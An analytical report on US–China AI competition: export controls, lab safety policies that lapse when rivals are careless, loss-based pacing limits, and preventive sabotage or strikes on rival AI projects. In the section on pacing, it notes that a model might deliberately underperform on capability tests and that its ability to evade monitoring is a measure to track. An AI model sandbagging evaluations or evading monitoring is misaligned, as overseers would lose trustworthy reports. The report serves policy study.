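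Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he doubts AI will transform the balance of power by 2028, because economies and armies took decades to absorb earlier technologies such as electricity. If AI takes ten years or more to have its main effect, China has time to develop its own high-end chips and a supply chain that later controls can't reach. The short-term benefit of the controls would then matter less than this long-term drawback.

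Others also expect the controls to backfire. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warning that Chinese companies will redesign their products to avoid American parts. It also quotes a Brookings Institution article suggesting that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently.

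Export controls could reduce the income that American chipmakers use to fund research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost US firms about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year. Only about $9 billion in new sales would go to mainland Chinese firms, and most of the rest would go to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. The forecast assumes a far more drastic policy than the present one, and it covers too short a time for Chinese firms to replace many American chips.

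Many participants in the dispute have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs huge amounts of compute itself, so it benefits if they have less. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and a former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the company and its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, were "key drivers" of the case for doing so. The US government also has an interest. When Trump allowed the H200 sales, he said that 25% would be paid to the United States, according to ArcaMax. Chinese executives who want more American chips have a reason to complain of shortages, and Chinese officials have a reason to call the controls futile. Their claims may all still be true, but independent estimates of Chinese compute would be better evidence.

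Anthropic and Jeffrey Ding could both be right about the controls' effects and still disagree about the policy, because they expect AI to matter at different times. The low estimates of Chinese chip output support Anthropic's position for the next few years. By the earlier calculation, a country that makes only a twentieth of its compute needs about nine years to recover, even if the controls double its home production every year. The controls have therefore probably reduced China's compute so far, while increasing its effort to do without American suppliers. China could recover sooner if AI speeds up the design of chips and chipmaking machines, as Anthropic expects.

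### Controls and a later agreed halt

The controls might help the United States and China agree on a halt later. A handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make nearly all the best AI chips, so inspectors could start from their sales records. The January 2026 rule improves those records by requiring exporters to have the chips tested and to list the buyer's remote users in China. A licensed sale is therefore more useful to inspectors than a refusal that sends the buyer to a smuggler or to Huawei. The Chip Security Act, a House bill, would add further protections to exported chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*.

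Inspectors' chip counts become less reliable as China makes more chips of its own. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips and inspectors can estimate Chinese production to within 10%. If Chinese factories make 200,000 chips a year, the estimate could be off by 20,000, too few for the run, but if they make 2 million, it could be off by 200,000, enough for four runs. Secret factories would make the estimate worse, and a state that has spent years hiding its suppliers from American officials may not want to reveal them to inspectors.

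In Gan's model of a pause, a lagging country with less compute takes longer to catch up, so a shortage of compute in China would also give the United States more warning of a breach. Anthropic adds that a large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Washington could, for example, offer chips in return for compliance, though that offer becomes less attractive as China's own chips improve. Liu and colleagues warn that controls can reduce such leverage by encouraging innovation in the target country.

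The damage to trust is harder to estimate. BIS justified even its looser January 2026 rule by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority". It announced the November rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for a halt was another way to keep China behind, especially if it froze each side's compute at its current level.

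Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Jeffrey Ding thinks tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if verification depends on devices built into chips. China would then have to trust monitoring devices from the country that had been trying to deny it chips, or persuade the United States to trust devices in Chinese chips.

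## Company promises that depend on competitors

Several AI companies have published the conditions under which they would abandon a restriction, which governments seldom do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers, the earliest from September 2023. A typical policy lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place before it trains or releases such a model. Some companies also reserve the right to relax these safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them.

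### Clauses that release a company

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes decisions about safeguards and a board committee oversees them. Nobody outside the company has to agree that a rival has released such a system.

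OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a spiral, because it keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than those of the least careful developer. But OpenAI has to know how careful that developer is, and companies keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them. Suppose two companies, A and B, have the same policy, and their safeguards rate 80 and 60 on some scale. A wrongly believes that B's rate only 40, so it lowers its own to 50, thinking they are still stronger than B's. B correctly sees that A's safeguards are now weaker than its own, and lowers its own to 55. Both companies have followed their policies, and both now have weaker safeguards than B had at the start.

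Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), warning that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether" others in the field "adopt similar protocols". A rival could therefore give Google a reason to abandon the framework just by lacking a similar policy, even if it released nothing dangerous. Such a rival would be easy to find, since two of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) got an F for their safety frameworks. Google published a new version of its framework in April 2026, with a section on governance. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement.

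### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model was becoming too capable for its safeguards. But a footnote said Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had reached a dangerous capability or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic itself would decide whether a rival had gone that far, and if it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

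The company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0, which Future AGI dates to 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

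The old and new policies differ most when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Under the old policy, Anthropic would hold back unless it found that a rival had gone ahead, whereas under the new one it carries on unless it finds that it is in the lead. Uncertainty about rivals is common, and a company that hears rumours of a stronger internal model elsewhere can sincerely conclude that it isn't leading. If every company had the new policy, the actual leader might not realise it was ahead and so might not pause.

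By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some cited conditions about competitors.

### Offers to stop if others stop

While companies were giving up promises to stop unilaterally, their leaders were offering to stop if competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he was inclined to support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he and Hassabis could settle the pace of development between themselves.

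In a report on 4 June, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The company saw an "enormous" incentive to defect quietly, because whoever continued "could inherit the lead". Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's analysis, although no worldwide pause could work without Beijing.

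On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The count later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

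The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies want to be able to slow down. But the signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, without committing to one. Almost all of them worked for four American companies, so we can infer little from the letter about what Chinese developers would do.

Amodei's September essay was more specific about which steps depend on others. Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries. It also requires government support, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third requires an agreement with authoritarian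 governments. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that it is too risky for any laboratory to slow down alone. But a company that sincerely offers to stop if the others do is in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The offers don't prove sincerity, because a company can make one to look responsible without having to change anything until the others stop.

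Actual pauses are better evidence than promises, because companies give something up to make them. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Kydd recommends gestures like these, but rivals can't easily judge how much a company gives up by making them. Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model, and a company that delays it can keep improving its existing models.

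### A limit measured by perplexity

A common limit requires a way to measure each company's progress. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. The model is given a passage it hasn't seen and assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. It scores well if it gave high probabilities to the fragments that actually came next. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

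OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the average uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments to choosing between 2.1.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safeguards improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on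 Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's provides for outside checks.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Between close rivals, that knowledge can itself intensify a race.

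Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses and explaining why they made a poor limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

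| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. If companies could gain nothing more from pretraining, they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

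Kaplan also thinks that loss is easy to game. With little effort, a developer can change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). For instance, it could leave a model slightly too unsure of all its predictions, which raises the loss, and correct this afterwards with a single adjustment.

Ajeya Cotra of METR defended the measure as "a natural metric to track and create limits around", and one of her colleagues thought it much better than compute, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Anthropic's figures support the colleague's point. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A limit on training compute at that level, like the one in the story of A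 and B, would not have restricted those models.

### Doubt when everyone complies

A measure that is easy to game does harm even if nobody games it. Suppose that companies A and B agree on a limit and both are complying. A is 70% confident that B is complying, but needs to be 80% confident to keep complying itself. B then reports a loss within the limit. If an honest company would report this 95% of the time and a cheating company could do so only 20% of the time, A's confidence should rise to 92%, and A will keep complying. But if a cheating company could produce the same report as easily as an honest one, A's confidence stays at 70%, and A races even though B has kept to the limit.

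B's lawful progress can make A more suspicious. Suppose B's next model is much better than its last because of reinforcement learning, which the agreement doesn't limit. A sees a big improvement from a company that is supposed to be holding back. If cheating would produce such a leap 90% of the time and lawful work 45% of the time, A's confidence that B is complying should fall from 70% to 54%. B can't clear itself by publishing its loss again, because A already distrusts that number.

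The companies would also disagree about what the limit was, because each measures loss on its own code. A loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not the same as 0.80 at Anthropic. A company with repetitive code would hit the limit with a weaker model than a company with unusual code, so each could suspect the other of choosing a lenient test. An outside evaluator could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character, but that wouldn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning or stop a company from deliberately worsening its own score.

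Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. The others are a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would verify the results. A cheating company would find it harder to distort all of these measures than just one. But with more measures, honest companies would also be more likely to get a suspicious result, and a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test.

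### Whether stopping alone helps

Critics see the conditions as an excuse. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weakening of earlier pledges a "moving goalpost". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A promise that lapses whenever someone else is less careful may never restrain anyone, because there is always someone less careful.

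The companies answer that if one of them stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In November he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still argued for a slower pace. The companies' argument is strongest when a reckless rival is close behind and the pause is long. A company that is six months ahead can stop for six weeks and still lead. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can withstand short interruptions, but not that they could withstand a year-long one.

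The argument that one more careless company adds little risk may be true once a rival has built a dangerous system. But if the report about the rival was wrong, the company that relaxes its safeguards creates the danger itself. A company should therefore require stronger evidence than it needs to suspect a rival before it uses a clause that lets it relax its safeguards, and it could ask an outsider to check that evidence.

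A company's unilateral restraint may also spread to its rivals, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says that when Anthropic hires people because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. Amodei has a company to promote, and a practice that attracts recruits is much easier to copy than a pause. If his account is right, though, a company that holds back has more influence on its rivals than the competitor clauses imply.

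A law that binds every developer in a country could remove part of the problem. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Under such a law, an American company could no longer cite a careless American rival as a reason to weaken its promises, but it could still cite a Chinese one.

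## Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

A company that suspects a rival of exceeding an agreed limit can loosen its own safeguards or lobby for a law. A government can also try to wreck the rival's project. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urged the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, wanted the planning to cover strikes on Chinese data centres but called them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the Developpez.com article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

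### Why a rising state's promises fail

State A can have a reason to attack State B preventively if B is about to become much stronger, even if A understands B perfectly and B means no harm today. B can promise not to use its new power against A, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how it can lead rational states to fight, and Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

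Suppose A and B each hold half of some influence that is worth 10 a year in total, and both look ten years ahead. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking all of it, worth 100, and each loses 20 in the war, so A can expect 30 from fighting. In a year, B will have a superintelligence and a 95% chance of winning any war. A could then no longer credibly threaten to fight, so B could take everything. Even if B handed over all its influence for the coming year, A would get only 10 by waiting. A therefore attacks, although an equal split for ten years would give each side 50. B would accept that split today, but A can't make B keep to it after the first year.

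The problem goes away if both states keep to a halt, because B never gets superintelligence. But if B secretly breaks the halt, the problem returns and is worse, because B has already broken one promise.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals while developing AI that might let it dominate them. They see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside what a dominant state could gain by breaking its word. American leaders, or their aims, may also change. A public promise normally has some force because other countries can later punish a state that breaks it, but a state that dominates everyone has little to fear from such punishment.

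A stronger promise would remove the United States' ability to break it. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a successor without this rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would limit itself that much, and China would need a way to verify the rule.

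Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival isn't sure that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it. If China thought the first two were each 50% likely and the third 40% likely, it would see only a 10% chance of the outcome it fears. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to last only until then.

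### The fear of being struck first

Fear of an imminent attack can lead a state to attack pre-emptively, whatever it expects the balance of power to be next year. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

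Suppose A would lose 100 if B struck first and 60 if it struck first itself. A should strike if it thinks the chance that B will attack is above 60%. If A would lose only 30 by striking first, the threshold falls to 30%. B makes the same calculation and knows that A does too, so a small fear on each side can grow just as the fear of racing did.

Fearon considers both kinds of attack in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND. He thinks a planned attempt to disarm a nuclear rival is unlikely. He worries more that, during a severe crisis or at the start of a war, each side might attack because it fears the other is about to. On this view, suspicion about a hidden AI project would be most dangerous if it arose when the two countries were already close to fighting over something else,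 such as Taiwan.

### How much suspicion is enough

Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B has a secret project that threatens it. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would stop the project, *L* what A would lose if the project succeeded, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation and blame. An attack is better than doing nothing if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

A should therefore attack only if its suspicion is above *C*/(*sL*). If *L* is 100, *s* is 0.5 and *C* is 20, the threshold is 40%. Other assumptions change it a great deal:

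| Situation | *L* | *s* | *C* | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 40% |
| **A thinks B's lead would be decisive** | 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 20% |
| **Cheap sabotage that seldom works** | 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |
| **Attack adds a 1% risk of a nuclear war costing 5,000** | 100 | 0.5 | 70 | No suspicion is enough |

In the earlier example, a single rumour raised A's suspicion to 23%, which would justify an attack in the second row but not in the first. Sabotage with few drawbacks for the attacker, such as malicious code, needs the least suspicion to justify it, so a suspicious state is likely to try it long before it considers missiles.

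The last row assumes that A thinks nuclear war would be 50 times worse than B's success. If A's leaders thought the two were equally bad, the 1% risk would add only 1 to the expected harm from attacking, and the threshold would be 42%. Patell and Guest warn that a government could come to think that saving its sovereignty justifies the risk of nuclear escalation.

The threshold also depends on whether A can wait. Suppose that in a month A will know for certain whether B has a project, and that an attack would then still have a 40% chance of success. By waiting, A avoids attacking B by mistake and gives up only a little if B is guilty. In the starting case, A should then attack today only if its suspicion is above 67%. But if B is moving the project underground and the chance of success in a month will be only 20%, a later attack won't be worthwhile, so waiting has no value and the threshold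 for attacking today falls back to 40%. An expected sharp drop in the chance of success can therefore make A attack on evidence that it would otherwise have taken a month to check.

### Attacks on programmes that don't exist

B's ability to hide its work creates another danger. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study a state that can secretly invest in military power. If its rival could see the investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the state and keep the peace. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to present its new power as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

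Suppose A has the payoffs of the starting case but cannot see what B does. A secret programme costs B 15 and is worth 25 if it survives. A would never attack if it knew B never cheated, so B could then cheat safely. But if B always cheated, A would always attack and destroy the programme half the time, so B would lose 2.5 on average by cheating. The other damage from an attack falls on B whether it cheats or not. Neither state can do better by changing its behaviour alone when B cheats 40% of the time and A attacks 80% of the time, which means that 60% of attacks hit a state with no secret programme.

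Better weapons don't prevent mistaken attacks. If A's attacks succeeded 80% of the time, A would be willing to attack when it saw a 25% chance that B was cheating. B would therefore cheat less often, in a quarter of cases, and three-quarters of A's attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that aren't arming.

Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States could not rule out hidden weapons programmes, expected fairly small losses, and attacked. Iraq turned out not to have the weapons. But American leaders also had other motives for removing Saddam Hussein, and nobody expects small losses in a war with China. The case is therefore better evidence of what a superpower might do to a weak state with a suspected AI project than of what two superpowers might do to each other.

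The danger of uncertainty also affects how fast AI should advance. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI could be more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. If she is right, a slowdown that leaves rivals guessing for longer adds to the danger. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. A slow but open programme would address both concerns, but the two governments have not yet accepted the openness it would require.

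### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and judges that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Its framework, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

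The first three correspond roughly to *L*, *s* and *C*. The fourth can lower the net cost of attacking. If A thinks there is a 50% chance of a later war that would cost it 20, and attacking now would replace that war, the net cost in the starting case falls to 10 and the threshold falls to 20%.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may be better able to sabotage a rival's project. An American government with a long lead, afraid that China would catch up, might therefore be quicker to bomb a hidden Chinese project than China would be to bomb an American one.

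The risk is greatest, in their analysis, if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Import AI points out that informing governments about how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Campaigners for a halt have the same problem, since the beliefs that would lead a government to agree to a halt could also lead it to attack a state it suspected of breaching the agreement.

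Fearon argues that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power is unlikely. To get one, a state would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile missiles and hidden weapons at the same time, and nobody could test its thousands of steps together in advance. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its routes and targets at random. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop bombs delivered by smugglers or underwater drones.

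Even enormous economic growth from AGI might not let a country conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can prevail, whereas older wars were more like a wrestling match between unequal bodies. CNAS adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed.

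If Fearon is right, *L* is smaller than many advocates of racing suppose and *C* is very large, so neither superpower has a good reason to attack the other's AI project. But this argument concerns AI that its owner controls. It is much less reassuring to a government that fears its rival will lose control, because a nuclear arsenal can't deter a system whose goals don't include protecting cities. Fearon takes no considered position on that danger.

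Leaders may also act on a mistaken view. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how near it is. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, found little sign in the United States or China of the beliefs that would lead to an attack. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Bessent's later warnings about China winning the race are harder to reconcile with these findings.

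### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The methods range from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the default situation and that governments should make it more stable. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to wreck any attempt to pull ahead.

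The threat of sabotage could support an agreed halt. In an earlier example, a halt made racing alone more rewarding, which raised the confidence a state needed that its rival was complying to 80%. If the threat of sabotage lowered the value of racing alone from 9 to 6, and the ability to sabotage a cheat raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 2, the required confidence would fall to 33%. A state could then tolerate much more doubt without racing, but it could also act on that doubt by sabotaging its rival's project.

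Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a personal probability:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, it would delay American development by at least six months with cyberattacks, sabotage or worse (about 60%).
- The United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

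Together, these figures give about a 25% chance that mutual sabotage slows AI development. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That wouldn't necessarily lead to war, because the United States might continue in underground data centres, but it is a large risk for a policy meant to bring stability.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr has since restated the paper's main objections, and Delaney has collected replies to such objections, some of them from a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja.

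One objection is that neither side could see the other's progress well enough to justify starting a war. Delaney replies that China has capable spies and that American companies probably can't keep them out. This answer is reasonable for a large American project but weaker for a secret military one. Spies who can follow a project's progress may also misjudge what the finished AI could do.

The critics also see no obvious point at which to attack. The usual candidate is when AI begins to improve itself, but companies already use AI in their research and could gradually give it more of the work. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries don't say exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. However, a vague line gives little guidance to a state that wants to comply.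 B could stay well below what it thinks is the limit and still alarm A.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that attacks could escalate. AI infrastructure is spread over hundreds of sites, so Mazarr thinks neither country could destroy the other's without nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a state that finished its superintelligence in time might be able to block the attack. Both would therefore feel pressure to act early. Defenders of MAIM expect China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show that it was serious while leaving time for talks. But if these attacks didn't delay the project for long, China would have to choose between giving up and using more violent ones.

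Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. In the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM would instead require both to stay ready to strike first. In Root's game, the two states actually sabotage each other, so the threat of sabotage does not guarantee that either will hold back.

### Making an attack less attractive

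Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three approaches, each of which can raise the formula's threshold. In the starting case, halving the attack's chance of success, doubling its cost or halving the loss A fears would each raise the threshold from 40% to 80%.

A state can lower the chance that an attack will succeed by hardening its data centres, spreading them out, keeping spare capacity and guarding its researchers. Mueller notes that the state pays for most of this in advance, and that the attacker will look for whatever is left unprotected. This approach can also include destroying a rival's weapons before the rival uses them, which would bring back the danger the approach was meant to avert.

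Threats of retaliation can discourage attacks. They work best against large, obvious attacks, such as a missile strike, and worst against quiet sabotage that the victim can't trace. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its weaker industry in return for damage to the leader's.

A state can reduce the loss its rival fears by sharing technology, opening its work to scrutiny or leaving its data centres exposed to attack. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they last only as long as the rival behaves well.

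These measures can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with security weak enough for rivals to see what is happening inside, while its opponents should want them hardened. Mueller favours measures that avoid this conflict, such as better ways to trace cyberattacks, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power AGI will bring.

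Two newer RAND proposals rely mainly on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race unfolds, rather than to win or slow it. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI progress. It rests on the judgement that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could seize control. If progress were sudden, the other preparations would still help, but the promises might not hold.

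Resilience could also make an agreed halt easier to keep. Before the halt in that example, A needed to be 67% confident that B would hold back too. If better defences raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 2, A would need only 50% confidence. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, and a halt depends on each side knowing where the other's data centres are. B might move its computers into a mountain only for protection, and A could not easily tell this from a breach. Spare capacity and better cybersecurity protect an AI industry without making it harder to inspect.

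### A right to attack in the treaty itself

An agreement can also say in advance what happens to a state that breaks it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China. The institute, an American organisation, thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Enforcement would start with ordinary pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, but would extend to disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. The draft text calls this last step "Protective Actions".

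Such a clause could deter a breach by making it less rewarding, and could avoid some of MAIM's problems. A numerical limit gives states a clearer line than a general ban on seeking dominance. Brundage distinguishes a threat to enforce agreed standards from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely partly because no such standards exist. Brundage also proposes a range of penalties, each with a clear trigger. They include cutting off chip supplies, switching off chips remotely, tariffs and embargoes, with military force only in extreme cases. Threats of small penalties are easier to believe because a state is more likely to carry them out.

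The line is less clear for research. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because better methods could make small training runs dangerous. Two governments could easily disagree about whether a project did that, so a state looking for an excuse to attack could find one more easily.

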